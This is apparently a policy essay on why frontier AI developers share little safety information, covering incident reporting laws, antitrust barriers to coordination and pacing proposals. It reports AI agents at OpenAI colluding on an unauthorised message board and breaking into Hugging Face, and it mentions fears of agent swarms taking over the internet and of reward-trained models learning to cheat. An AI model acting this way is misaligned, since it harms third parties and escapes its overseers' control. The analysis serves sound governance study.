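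Hugging Face ran into a different coordination problem while investigating the attack. It first tried to use commercial frontier models, but their safeguards blocked the work because they couldn't distinguish a defender from an attacker. It then used GLM-5.2, a Chinese model that it could run on its own computers. OpenAI later added Hugging Face to a programme that gives trusted defenders more access to its models. If developers had agreed in advance on how to recognise a company under attack, Hugging Face could have had that access when it needed it.

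*The Coordination Gap in Frontier AI Safety Policies* (Mengesha, 2026) argues that such gaps are to be expected. Developers' safety policies concentrate on preventing accidents, and each company writes its own. A joint response is a public good, so each company has reason to let others provide it. Free tools for cyber defence are easier to provide, because companies can contribute them without revealing their own failures. *The OpenAI Hack Is Fueling a New Fight Over Open-Source AI* (Perrigo, 2026) reports that dozens of companies led by Nvidia had formed an alliance to develop such tools within a week of OpenAI's announcement.

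### What outside assessors see

OpenAI let three outsiders investigate the break-in, two from METR and one from Redwood Research. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) reports that they worked at OpenAI's premises for a total of six days. They found that about 1,200 agents had communicated on an unauthorised message board and about 700 had joined the attack. OpenAI could redact the report, but METR wrote that OpenAI had removed nothing important to METR's conclusions except in the places marked. Readers therefore know more than OpenAI alone would have told them, but have to trust METR's judgement of what was important.

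METR wants such investigations to go further. According to The Decoder, it wants independent researchers to establish which safeguards were active, whether agents deceived people or colluded, and whether particular training caused the behaviour. The researchers would also judge whether the developer's planned fix would work. METR acknowledges that this could take weeks or months, and suggests publishing the basic facts first.

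Assessors sometimes examine risks before an accident happens. METR, for example, has reported on the risks from agents that developers were using internally in February and March 2026. Anthropic has had embedded evaluators since September, and they may notice a gradual change that evaluators visiting for six days would miss. But they shorten the deployment lag only if they are allowed to tell rivals promptly what they find.

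Assessors also depend on what employees tell them, and recent dismissals at OpenAI may have made employees' communication with them harder. On 9 October 2026 the company announced that it had dismissed three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni, for a "breach of trust". *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (Associated Press, 2026) gives both sides' accounts. OpenAI said an investigation had found that the researchers broke its policies on handling sensitive information, and that the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out". The researchers dispute this and accuse the company of putting its own interests before safety. Korbak said that talking to METR was his job, and that he was told the problem was how he had communicated with it.

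Nobody can settle this without seeing the messages. A company has a legitimate interest in controlling which secrets it shares, even with an assessor it has invited in. But the three researchers also wrote that they feared the dismissals had discouraged open disagreement about safety. Whichever account is right, assessors will learn less if the remaining staff worry about their jobs whenever they answer a question.

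The law offers whistleblowing employees limited protection. Winshell (2025) found in *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections* that late amendments to the state's AI safety law narrowed the group of people it protects.

Six companies promised more outside checks when they signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence on 29 September 2026. (The Trump administration uses "super intelligence" for all AI.) *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes the accord's four layers. Each company should have internal controls, a team that checks them, an independent outside auditor, and a committee of independent directors that receives everyone's reports. According to Reuters, the White House said in December that the companies had agreed to have their internal teams and auditors in place by the end of the year.

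None of the four layers requires a developer to tell its rivals anything. An auditor who discovers a dangerous failure that other companies share could report it only to the client's board. The companies did agree to meet regularly to develop standards and best practices. Those meetings could matter because SpaceX and Nvidia signed the accord but don't belong to the Frontier Model Forum. But the accord is voluntary, and Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called it only "a start".

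### What the law requires, and who gets to read it

California's frontier AI law, SB 53, took effect in January 2026. It requires large developers to publish a framework explaining how they manage catastrophic risks, and a report whenever they release a new frontier model. They must also send the state's Office of Emergency Services regular summaries of the catastrophic risks they see in using their models internally, and report critical safety incidents within 15 days. Rivals can read the published documents, but developers may remove trade secrets from them first. The incident reports and risk summaries are exempt from the state's public records law, so rivals can't read them. The office will publish an annual summary of incidents starting in 2027, without identifying the companies.

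*Trust but Verify* (Ziosi, 2026) explains the reasoning behind California's law. Companies know the most about their own models, so the state trusts them to design their safety practices and disclose the evidence, and government bodies check their claims. New York and Illinois have since passed similar laws, which AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) compares with California's.

The July break-in exposed a weakness in SB 53. California said the incident didn't meet the law's reporting threshold (Pho, 2026, *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks*). The law defines a critical safety incident largely by deaths, injuries or catastrophic harm, and nobody was hurt. A near miss can be as informative as an accident, but the law lets developers keep most near misses to themselves.

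*OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack* (Constantin, 2026) reports that OpenAI made this request in August 2026, having earlier opposed the law. OpenAI may have changed its mind about the risks, but it has also already suffered the embarrassment of disclosure and gains if the law makes its competitors disclose too. Its request therefore doesn't tell us much about how willing it would be to go first in reporting the next incident.

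The European Union's AI Act gives regulators access to some of what developers keep private. Companies that offer the most capable general-purpose models in the EU must report serious incidents to the European Commission's AI Office "without undue delay". The AI Office can also demand technical documents, including figures on the computing power a company used to train a model, but it must keep trade secrets confidential. Competitors see little more than a public summary of the training data.

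The AI Office gained the power to enforce these rules on 2 August 2026 and sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. OpenAI and Anthropic both received requests about their summer incidents. The AI Office sent them after deciding that the documents the companies had volunteered were not enough, Euronews reported in *EU's AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026).

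It's unclear which incidents the EU AI Act requires companies to report. OpenAI told the AI Office about the Hugging Face break-in. Herbosch (2026), in *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting*, argues that the Act required this but may not cover future incidents. Other lawyers dispute that the reporting duty applied even in July. Euractiv's *OpenAI n'a pas signalé un incident de sécurité* reported that OpenAI filed no formal report on an incident it discovered later, although the AI Office knew of it and was in contact with OpenAI. The Act doesn't say exactly how serious an incident must be before a company has to report it.

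Under these laws, information goes mainly to governments. A regulator that receives the same warning from two developers could alert the others, much as the World Health Organization alerts countries to outbreaks. California's annual summary will be too slow for that, and too general to help a developer know what to look for in its own records.

### What developers seldom share

| What a developer knows | What rivals learn | What governments learn |
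|---|---|---|
| Jailbreaks and outside threats | A good deal, if they belong to the Forum | Some, voluntarily |
| Accidents during testing | Mostly what the developer or the victim publishes | Reports of incidents above a threshold |
| Capabilities of unreleased models | Little before release | Some test results and risk summaries |
| Computing power and training plans | Selected figures, and whatever they can estimate | Training compute, if the EU asks |
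| How much AI speeds up the developer's own research | Selected figures | Little more than rivals do |

The July break-in accidentally revealed an unreleased model that rivals might otherwise never have known about. OpenAI described the more capable of the models involved as a research prototype that it had never intended to release, and it has since shut the prototype down.

Governments can sometimes learn about such models earlier. Meserole told Congress that many frontier developers have voluntary arrangements with the US government, including its Center for AI Standards and Innovation. In May 2026 Google, Microsoft and xAI agreed to let the government review models for national security risks before release. A developer can more easily show a model to the government than to its rivals, because the government doesn't sell a competing product.

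Plans and computing power are harder to disclose than past accidents. Rivals can estimate some of a developer's computing power from its data centres and chip purchases, but not how it divides those chips between training, research and serving customers. Developers publish some figures on research automation, such as how much of their code AI writes, but they measure it in different ways and choose when to publish, so the figures are hard to compare. Even a company that writes most of its code with AI may be progressing at its usual speed.

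Commercial value explains secrecy about methods and plans well, because a rival that learns which approach worked can save months of failed experiments. It explains secrecy about general progress less well, because developers regularly advertise their test scores once a model is ready to sell. Before then, they may also keep quiet to avoid disappointing investors if the model turns out badly, or losing sales of the current model to customers who decide to wait.

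Liability became a more serious concern in 2026. *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public by building AI without safeguards* (*Los Angeles Times*, 2026) reported that the state sued on 16 November over the July break-in. Much of the evidence in such a case can come from the developer's own disclosures, which gives developers a reason not to publish incidents. But hiding an incident could make a later lawsuit worse, so fear of lawsuits is most likely to silence a developer when outsiders could not find out about the incident.

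Mengesha adds that companies benefit from being vague. A company that publishes exactly what would make it pause has less room to negotiate with regulators and competitors, and looks bad if those conditions are met and it carries on. He proposes that developers, cloud providers and governments file plans with a public authority for what they would do in a range of emergencies. A company might have to post a bond that it would lose if it failed to act. Nobody has tried this with AI developers. The treaty evidence suggests that the bond would matter more than the filing, since transparency without penalties had no detectable effect in treaties.

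Some commitments already depend on information that developers don't share. Mengesha notes that Anthropic allows itself to lower certain safeguards if another developer passes a dangerous level of capability without those safeguards. Anthropic can apply that rule reliably only if it knows what its rivals have built. If it overestimates their capabilities, it could weaken its own safeguards unnecessarily.

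Developers can fairly object that some secrecy protects the public. A published jailbreak helps attackers until every affected company has fixed the flaw, and detailed results from biological weapons tests could help someone make such a weapon. For this reason, the Forum plans to share some safety tools only privately. Security specialists have long reported flaws to a product's maker first and to everyone else after a fix, as OpenAI did with the software flaw its models had found.

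That practice justifies withholding details for a while, or from most people, but not hiding the fact that something happened. OpenAI's first announcement left out much of the technical detail, yet Anthropic learned enough from it to start searching its own records. Secrecy about capability is harder to judge. A close rival might respond to an impressive score by cutting its safety testing, but secrecy also protects a developer's lead, and outsiders can't tell which reason led to it.

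## Does competition law stop AI developers from coordinating?

AI developers often cite competition law as a reason for telling one another so little. In the United States, where most frontier developers are based, the law probably lets them share almost any safety warning. Exchanging plans is legally riskier, and a private agreement to slow down is probably illegal.

### What the Sherman Act forbids

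Section 1 of the Sherman Act of 1890 bans contracts and conspiracies "in restraint of trade". Nearly every contract restrains somebody, so courts apply the ban only to unreasonable restraints. They treat a few kinds of agreement as illegal *per se*, such as agreements between rivals to fix prices or divide up customers. Once a plaintiff proves that companies made such an agreement, their reasons for making it don't matter.

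Courts judge most other agreements by their effects, under the "rule of reason". The plaintiff has to show harm to competition, such as higher prices or worse products. The companies can then point to benefits, and the plaintiff can reply that the companies could have achieved the same benefits with less harm.

Both tests require an agreement, so a developer that delays its own model doesn't break section 1, even if it hopes rivals will follow. Rivals may also lobby together for a law that would slow them all down, because the Supreme Court has protected joint lobbying since 1961.

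The penalties help explain why company lawyers are cautious. Executives can go to prison for the worst offences, and private plaintiffs who win can collect three times their losses.

Courts usually judge an exchange of information by its effects, but they also treat it as possible evidence of a secret agreement. In 1921 the Supreme Court ruled against hardwood producers that had sent one another detailed reports of their sales, prices and stocks while urging restraint in production. Four years later it allowed makers of maple flooring to share average costs and past sales. In *Todd v. Exxon* (2001), a federal appeals court said that an exchange is more dangerous to competition when a few companies dominate the market, and when the information is recent or about the future, identifies individual companies, and isn't available to the public.

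### A jailbreak, a training schedule and a delay

Suppose a developer tells four rivals about a jailbreak that gets their models to explain how to make a weapon. The warning makes everyone's product safer and doesn't involve prices or output, so a court would find hardly any harm to competition. But if the companies then agreed to refuse service to a customer that one of them suspected of an attack, the customer could accuse them of a boycott. The companies can reduce this risk by deciding separately whether to serve that customer.

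Now suppose the developer tells one rival that it will start training its next model in March and release it in September. These plans are secret, and the market has few leading companies. The rival might decide it could safely delay its own expensive training run, and customers would wait longer for a better model even though neither company had promised anything. A court would probably weigh the effects of sharing the schedule, but if the two companies understood that neither would go faster, the schedule could become evidence of an illegal agreement.

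An agreement to delay a release is the hardest of the three to defend. Felstead (2026), in *How Antitrust Can Promote AI Safety Collaborations*, considers a scheme in which developers tell one another when a model fails a safety test, and all pause until they have dealt with the danger. He thinks this could be the most useful safety measure available, but that a court could easily see it as an agreement to restrict output, which is a classic offence under the Sherman Act.

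Developers might not be able to defend an agreement to slow down by arguing that racing is dangerous. In 1978 the US Supreme Court ruled against a professional society of engineers that had banned its members from competing on price. The society made much the same argument, that competition would lead to cheap and unsafe buildings, and the court refused to consider a defence based on the idea that "competition itself is unreasonable".

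Developers might do better to agree on a test. Courts generally weigh the effects of industry standards, because common standards can improve products. If developers agreed only on how to measure a danger, and each decided for itself what to do about a bad result, they would face much less legal risk than if they agreed on a date.

Joint delays raise suspicion under competition law because they can be profitable even when there is no danger. Suppose two developers each earn 30 from subscriptions, and each can spend 10 on training a better model. If only one trains, it takes 15 of its rival's revenue and ends up with 35. If both train, neither takes revenue from the other, and each ends up with 20. If they agree not to train, each keeps 30, but their customers don't get better models. A court therefore can't tell from the companies' willingness to slow down whether they fear a disaster or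 just want to save money.

This worry has a precedent. In 1969 the US Justice Department sued the four largest American carmakers, which had agreed to share their research on pollution controls. It alleged that they had used the arrangement to delay installing the equipment. The companies settled without admitting this.

### Does legal doubt really deter sharing?

*Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks* (Felstead, 2025) reports that Anthropic told the US government in 2024 that regulators should explain which kinds of safety coordination the law permits. OpenAI and Google DeepMind have also suggested that the law is an obstacle, according to Just Security's *Antitrust Uncertainty and AI Security Collaboration* (August 2026). It reports that employees of leading developers often say, off the record, that their own lawyers' concerns are a central reason the companies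 don't collaborate more. The head of the Frontier Model Forum told Congress that its members had to be careful even in discussing how to detect foreign companies copying their models, and had not discussed how to stop the copying.

According to these accounts, uncertainty about what the law allows hinders coordination as much as the law itself does. A researcher who finds a flaw wants to call a counterpart at another company that day, but whether the call is legal depends on details that a lawyer needs time to examine. The Justice Department will review a proposed collaboration in advance and say whether it intends to sue, but the review often takes months.

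Nearly all of this evidence comes from companies or from people who want to change the law. The Just Security article comes from people who work through the Law Reform Institute, which advised the sponsors of a bill on the subject and supports it. A company can blame its lawyers when it doesn't want to share, and it may want an exemption for commercial reasons. Even some supporters of a change seem to suspect that companies use the law as an excuse. Sunny Gandhi of Encode AI, an advocacy group, said that once companies can coordinate without legal risk, "they lose the excuse for staying silent".

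Developers' behaviour doesn't show how much competition law deters them from coordinating. OpenAI and Anthropic tested each other's models in 2025, so the law didn't prevent all cooperation. Felstead suggests that they may have tested only released models because they feared regulators, but ordinary commercial secrecy would explain this equally well. A review that takes months is too slow for an urgent warning but quick enough for a standing arrangement. Companies that have complained since 2024 have had time to ask for a review.

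Computer security provides partial evidence of how much competition law deters coordination. In 2014 the Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission, which both enforce US competition law, found that some companies hesitated to share information about cyberattacks because of legal advice. The agencies said in a statement that competition law shouldn't prevent such sharing, and the next year Congress included an exemption from that law in the Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act. Most companies in the government's information exchange still contributed little, so legal doubt wasn't the only obstacle.

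### The dispute of 2026

In December 2024 the two agencies withdrew guidelines they had issued in 2000, which left American companies with less official guidance on working with competitors. The guidelines described how the agencies judged collaborations and which ones they were unlikely to challenge. On 23 February 2026 the agencies asked the public whether to issue new ones, according to a comment by a researcher at George Mason University's Mercatus Center. Several research groups replied that any new guidance should cover AI safety. In April Omeed Assefi, then acting head of the Justice Department's antitrust division, said he wanted the United States to be "a giant in the AI space" but didn't want companies to break the law by sharing information, as Semafor's *DOJ antitrust chief wants US to be AI giant* (2026) reported. The agencies had issued no guidance on AI by early August.

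Senators Jim Banks, a Republican, and Adam Schiff, a Democrat, introduced the Collaboration on Adversarial Threats and Security Risks Act (S. 5105) on 23 July. A Republican and a Democrat in the House sponsored a companion bill, H.R. 9914. *Sens. Banks and Schiff Introduce Bill to Help American AI Companies* (Office of Senator Jim Banks, 2026) presents the Senate bill mainly as a defence against Chinese espionage and lists Google among its supporters. *Senators sought to add AI antitrust exemption to defense bill* (Gold, 2026) reports that senators had also secured a narrow antitrust exemption in a version of the annual defence bill earlier in the year.

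The argument became much more heated on 12 September, when Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published an essay urging developers to slow down together. He asked the government to help with talks on slowing down, or at least to issue "a narrow waiver" for some conversations about safety. The heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and SpaceXAI, SpaceX's AI business, publicly welcomed his proposals the same day. OpenAI's Sam Altman added that developers didn't need to wait for an exemption to start work.

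Six days later, four subscribers to the companies' chatbots sued Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google in a federal court in California. They argue that the companies illegally agreed to slow down, which would make paid subscriptions less valuable (Fortune, *Lawsuit claims Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google violated antitrust laws*, 2026). They want to represent all paying subscribers in the country. They also cite a July statement in which senior employees of several developers acknowledged the pressure not to slow down alone (Huamani, *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement*, 2026). The plaintiffs don't object to a company slowing down by itself, or to companies asking for regulation or an exemption.

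The plaintiffs may have trouble proving an agreement. Since 2007 the Supreme Court has required plaintiffs in such cases to describe facts that suggest one, and similar behavior by rivals isn't enough. Public replies endorsing a rival's proposal come closer to an agreement than similar behavior does, but welcoming the idea of a slowdown is different from promising to delay a particular model. Altman's remark could help either side, because he might have meant joint restraint or only safety work that is plainly legal.

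Whatever its merits, the suit was filed within a week, which is better evidence of legal risk than the companies' own complaints. Class actions of this kind commonly take years, so developers will probably have to decide what to tell one another before the courts give a clear answer.

The US government has shown little sympathy for AI companies' requests to coordinate. Law360's *FTC Chair Wary Of AI's Dual Push For Regs, Antitrust Shield* reports that FTC chair Andrew Ferguson questioned the sincerity of companies that ask for more safety regulation while seeking permission to agree on limits. The two requests are compatible, since a company that feared a race might accept either remedy. Ferguson isn't against guidance in general, since he voted against withdrawing the old guidelines in 2024. President Trump also rejected the calls for regulation and described efforts to limit AI as part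 of a "conspiracy". His administration called the companies' bid for a broad exemption from Congress and regulators "moat-digging", implying that they want to keep newcomers out (Law360, *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'*).

The two bills will lapse if Congress doesn't pass them before its term ends in early January 2027. Their sponsors could try to attach the text to another bill, such as the defence bill, which Congress was still working on in early December.

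### What the bill would protect

A U.S. Senate bill, the *Collaboration on Adversarial Threats and Security Risks Act*, would exempt two kinds of cooperation from competition law. Companies could share information or help one another to deal with certain risks from AI. They could also agree to delay or limit the development, training or release of AI to reduce those risks, if they first notified the Justice Department of the specific risk and what they planned to restrict.

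The bill covers six risks:

- theft, copying or hostile use of AI by China, Russia, North Korea or Iran
- substantial help with chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear or cyber weapons
- serious disruption of critical infrastructure
- loss of people's ability to monitor, control or shut down an AI system
- AI that improves itself, or other AI, in ways that could lead to any of these
- unauthorised access that could lead to any of these, or that benefits one of the four countries

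A company that received information could use it only for security and would need reasonable controls to limit other uses. If sued, the companies would have to prove that they had acted in good faith and that at most an insubstantial part of what they did had another purpose. Even then, the Justice Department could ask a court to stop them, but it would have to show that their cooperation was likely to increase the risks overall.

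Most warnings about serious jailbreaks would easily qualify. A training schedule might qualify if it helped rivals prepare for one of the six risks, but the company that received it would have to keep it from the people who plan its products. That could be almost impossible when the same few executives make decisions about both safety and training.

The bill would also protect joint delays, which the sponsors' announcement doesn't mention. The companies would have to give notice but wouldn't have to wait for approval. The bill sets no limit on how long a delay could last, and it would keep the notice secret, so customers might never learn why a model was late. However, the companies would have to name a specific risk, not just say that AI was moving too fast. If challenged, they would also have to prove that reducing that risk was practically their only purpose. That could be difficult if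 the delay also saved them money, as in the example of the two developers.

With an exemption, developers could probably also sign a contract that courts would enforce, instead of a self-enforcing agreement. The contract would bind the companies that signed it, but it wouldn't make other companies join. The Montreal Protocol used trade restrictions to put pressure on countries that stayed out. If developers persuaded chip makers and cloud providers not to serve a company that wouldn't slow down, they would be organising a boycott, and the bill's protection for joint delays doesn't clearly cover that.

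### Safe harbour or moat?

A safe harbour is a rule that protects companies from legal action as long as they stay within stated limits. Felstead favours a narrow one. He says the agencies could issue new guidelines, or Congress could pass an exemption like the one for cybersecurity or amend the National Cooperative Research and Production Act. Under that Act, courts weigh the effects of joint research, and successful plaintiffs can recover only their actual losses. The Act excludes agreements to restrict output, but Felstead would let it cover pauses with a demonstrable link to a danger, provided the process was open, temporary and subject to review. On these points his proposal is stricter than the Senate bill.

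Guidelines would be quickest, but they wouldn't have prevented the September lawsuit, because the agencies can't bind private plaintiffs or state governments. An informal waiver from the White House would have the same weakness. In 1940 the Supreme Court rejected oil companies' defence that government officials had known of their scheme and approved it. The Defense Production Act of 1950 offers a possible way around this, because it lets the government sponsor voluntary agreements and gives companies that follow them a defence in court. The government used it in 2020 for medical supplies during the Covid-19 pandemic.

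Other people think developers can do enough under existing law. Altman's comment comes close to this view, and the subscribers who sued argue that each company should be responsible for its own restraint. Existing law allows a lot, including most safety warnings, independent pauses and joint lobbying. But permission to slow down alone does little to help a developer that would slow down only if its rivals did.

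The Just Security article gives an example. The US government has asked developers to let it examine new models for 30 days before release. Several companies might allow more time if the others did too, but agreeing to do so could break competition law. The government could avoid much of this problem by asking each company separately for 90 days, although each would then have to guess how its rivals had answered. A law requiring 90 days would remove the guesswork and wouldn't need an exemption.

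Hanley and Rao (2026), in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*, call the companies' request for an exemption "a ruse", though they accept that some structured talks on safety could go ahead. The objection is serious, because the leading developers would save money on training and help decide which risks justified a delay. But "moat-digging" is an odd description of a purely voluntary slowdown. Newcomers that didn't join could use the time to catch up, so the slowdown would protect the leaders only if something also held the newcomers back, such as costly rules for everyone.

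| | Warning about a dangerous jailbreak | Training schedule | Joint delay of a release |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Existing law** | Almost certainly allowed | Risky | Probably illegal |
| **The Senate bill** | Protected | Protected only if used for security alone | Protected after notice to the Justice Department |
| **Felstead's change to the research law** | Allowed | Weighed for its effects | Allowed for a specific danger, for a limited time |
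| **Opponents of an exemption** | Allowed | Risky | Only if the government requires it |

The Senate bill covers both exchanges of warnings and joint delays, but Congress could consider them separately. Protecting exchanges of warnings would pose little danger to customers and might speed up urgent calls between researchers. Joint delays could do more for safety if protected, but also more harm if companies abused the protection. A bill covering only warnings would address most of the in-house lawyers' concerns without settling whether rivals should be allowed to slow down together.

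### Why an American exemption wouldn't be enough

Article 101 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union bans agreements whose aim or effect is to restrict competition. Companies can still defend such an agreement if they prove that it improves products or technical progress, that consumers get a fair share of the benefit, that the restriction is indispensable, and that enough competition remains. This gives them more room to justify an agreement than they have under American law when a court condemns it outright. But if they fail to prove all four points, the European Commission can fine them up to 10% of their worldwide sales.

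The EU also has a standing exemption for some joint research, though it restricts agreements between rivals to limit output. The exemption generally doesn't cover competitors that together hold more than a quarter of the market, so the leading AI developers might be too large to use it.

The European Commission has already punished companies for agreeing to hold back a technology. In 2021 it fined Volkswagen and BMW €875 million for agreeing with Daimler not to compete on cleaning diesel exhaust better than the law required. Daimler escaped a fine by reporting the cartel. The Commission accepted the carmakers' work on a common filler neck for the tanks of cleaning fluid. AI developers could likewise expect little trouble over a common reporting format, but a great deal over a secret agreement to hold back better models. They would have a stronger justification than the carmakers if they were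 delaying a dangerous product, since the carmakers were delaying a cleaner one.

An American exemption wouldn't bind the European Commission, which can act against agreements between foreign companies that affect the European market. The leading developers sell their models there, so a delay agreed in California would also affect customers in Paris. They could leave Europe out of the agreement, but that would make little sense if they were delaying a model's training rather than its sale in a particular country.

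China's competition law also bars competitors from agreeing to restrict the development of new technology, although it allows exceptions in the public interest. The American bill would be an awkward starting point for an agreement with Chinese developers, because it would let American companies work together against certain risks, including some AI development by Chinese-controlled companies. A worldwide slowdown would therefore need permission from several governments, or a common requirement that each imposed on its own companies.

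## Why have developers not agreed on a common pace of development?

Even with permission from every competition authority, developers would still have to decide what to limit, where to start, and what to do about a company that broke the limit. In 2026 the heads of most leading developers said that AI was moving too fast, but they have hardly begun to settle these details.

Developers' earlier promises are a weak basis for agreeing on a common pace. In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit group, published an open letter asking all developers to stop training models more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. More than 30,000 people signed, including Elon Musk, who had incorporated his own AI company that month, but no developer paused. That July, seven companies promised the White House that they would test models before release and protect their weights, and others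 joined later. *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) scored 16 companies on public evidence. The average score was just over half of the available points, and 11 companies scored zero for securing weights, though some may have had good security without disclosing it. At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, 16 companies, later 20, promised to publish the level of risk they would consider intolerable, and not to build or release a model that exceeded it. About a dozen had published something by the spring of 2025. Each company chose its own level, so even full compliance wouldn't have set a common pace.

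### What developers proposed in 2026

In July, 1,171 employees of AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), which calls for the US government to support an international effort to develop tools for deliberately slowing automated AI research. They did not ask anyone to slow down yet. The signatories include the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta AI, Jakub Pachocki and Shengjia Zhao, as well as Google DeepMind's chief strategy officer and Anthropic's Dario Amodei.

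John Schulman, chief scientist of the AI company Thinking Machines, wrote that he signed because the statement helps establish "common knowledge" that coordination may be needed. Something is common knowledge when everybody knows it, knows that the others know it, and so on. Common knowledge is useful in a stag hunt. But signing required no sacrifice from anyone, so it is weak evidence of what the signatories' employers would do.

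In September, Amodei (2026) went further in *We Must Pace the Frontier*. He wrote that slowing down had made little sense in 2023, when models were too weak to teach researchers much about the dangers of stronger ones. He changed his mind because AI had begun to speed up AI research and because OpenAI's agents had broken into Hugging Face in July. He worried that within 6 to 12 months a similar swarm of agents could use a network of hijacked computers to take over the entire internet. He thought an extra year or two could greatly reduce the risk if developers spent it on alignment.

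His plan has three steps. First, developers let in embedded evaluators, which Anthropic committed to doing regardless of what others did. Second, developers in democratic countries agree on safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress, with legal help from their governments. Third, those governments try to reach an understanding with authoritarian governments.

Sam Altman of OpenAI, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Musk all welcomed the essay. Ten days later, ChinaTechNews' *Everyone in AI wants to be stopped, so why is nobody stopping* (2026) pointed out that all of them were still building the technology they said they feared. The White House's science adviser had told the companies they were free to stop if they thought their products were dangerous.

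Some of that support may turn into the standards body that Google, OpenAI and Anthropic are planning. Common tests are easier to agree on than a common speed, and any rule that made progress conditional on safety would need such tests. However, the companies plan to do without government oversight, and former regulator Tom Wheeler, who wrote *Why AI safety requires more than industry self-regulation*, is among those who doubt that this is enough.

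On 30 November Anthropic and OpenAI each published a proposal, hours apart. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, suggested five principles for American legislation:

- risk assessments
- testing and auditing
- embedded evaluators
- speed limits to prevent full recursive self-improvement, in which AI builds its own successors
- pacing the frontier as a whole

The speed limit he suggested would have developers wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a significantly stronger model to improve the next one. *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security* (Johnson, 2026) describes two routes to pacing. A law could limit the computing power that goes into AI research, or it could block new models until their developers had matching safeguards. Amodei is open to both but prefers the second, because it rewards companies for making safer technology.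 He would let a federal standards centre decide when a pause was warranted.

Anthropic also took some steps alone. It delayed its next model's pretraining, the long first stage in which a model learns from text, by at least six weeks. It will also observe a waiting period, though of 14 days rather than Amodei's own 60 to 90. The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (2026) attributes the difference to investors who want new models. This explanation is plausible but speculative.

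In OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, Altman and the company's president, Greg Brockman, propose limits on how far AI may exceed human ability, which they present as necessary to keep people in control. The limits could rise as safety methods and human abilities improve, and a developer would have to show that it had adequate safeguards before passing each one. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*, notes that they did not specify where the first limit should be, who would check, or what would happen to a company that ignored it.

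### Choosing a measure

The word "pacing" covers several policies. Leicht (2026), in *Putting Pacing Into Practice*, distinguishes limits on inputs (such as computing power), safety gates that a developer must pass before continuing, and speed limits that allow only so much progress at a time. Input limits are popular because they are easy to measure and agree to, but Leicht thinks they are also fairly easy to game.

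OpenAI's preferred measure is perplexity, which shows how well a model predicts text. Suppose a model reads a sentence one word at a time and gives the four words that actually come next probabilities of 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and 1/16. Their product is 1/1,024, and the fourth root of that, about 0.177, is the typical probability the model gave to the right word. Perplexity is 1 divided by this number, or about 5.7, which is the same uncertainty as choosing among 5.7 equally likely words. Lower perplexity means better prediction. Researchers usually report the logarithm of perplexity, called loss, and measure it after pretraining.

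Lorica (2026) says in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* that perplexity has held up well as a measure of progress while many benchmarks became obsolete. It also reflects improvements in training methods, which a cap on computing power would miss. Under Pachocki's proposal, each developer would commit not to pass an agreed level of loss and other measurements until its ability to understand and monitor AI had reached a particular milestone.

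Kaplan (2026), Anthropic's chief science officer, gave the company's reply in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*. He calls loss an excellent research tool but objects to basing a limit on it. Loss leaves out the second stage of training, reinforcement learning, which teaches models to solve problems and write code by rewarding good results. Developers could game the measure, and a limit on it would push them to get more out of reinforcement learning. That brings its own alignment problems, because a model rewarded for results can learn to cheat.

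OpenAI's own figures support the main objection. Lorica cites GPT-4o and o3, which had roughly the same loss but scored 127 and 149 on an index of capability. Mowshowitz (2026) observes in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* that GPT-4 and GPT-5.2 also differed little in pretraining, although OpenAI built them almost three years apart. So a limit on loss set just beyond GPT-4's in 2023 would have allowed nearly everything OpenAI released until late 2025, including its first reasoning models.

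In *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%*, Ivanov tried to measure how much progress would continue under a cap on perplexity. Among reasoning models that anyone can download, those with the same perplexity still improved over time, about half as fast as the best such models overall (the plausible range is 35% to 75%). If this holds for the leading developers, which Ivanov isn't sure of, a cap could at most halve the speed of progress. In practice it would presumably do less, because developers would move staff and chips to work the cap didn't restrict.

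Comparing companies is harder still, because their models split text into pieces, called tokens, in different ways. If two models predict a passage equally well, but one splits it into 100 tokens and the other into 80, the first might have a perplexity of 5.7 and the second 8.7, which makes the second look much worse. Measuring per character would fix this. The companies would also need a common passage that none of them had trained on, and whoever held it could give one of them an advantage by leaking it.

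Perplexity can still be useful. Pachocki suggested using it alongside other measurements, which meets part of Kaplan's objection, and developers could track reinforcement learning separately. The exchange may also matter more than the metric, because both companies disclosed information that developers usually hide. OpenAI's figures included an unreleased model, and Pachocki acknowledged that they give competitors a clearer picture of the company's position. Kaplan responded within two weeks by publishing Anthropic's curve "in kind".

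### Fixing a starting point

A freeze favors whoever is ahead, while a common ceiling favors those behind. Suppose developer A has a capability of 100 and B has 90. If they freeze, A keeps its lead of 10 indefinitely. If they agree that neither may pass 110 for now, A gets there first and has to wait while B catches up. A limit on the rate of progress would preserve the gap, as a freeze would, so B will object to both.

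The United States, Britain and Japan faced this problem in 1922, when they fixed their battleship fleets in a ratio of 5:5:3. Many Japanese officers resented the smaller share, and in 1934 Japan gave notice that it was leaving the treaty.

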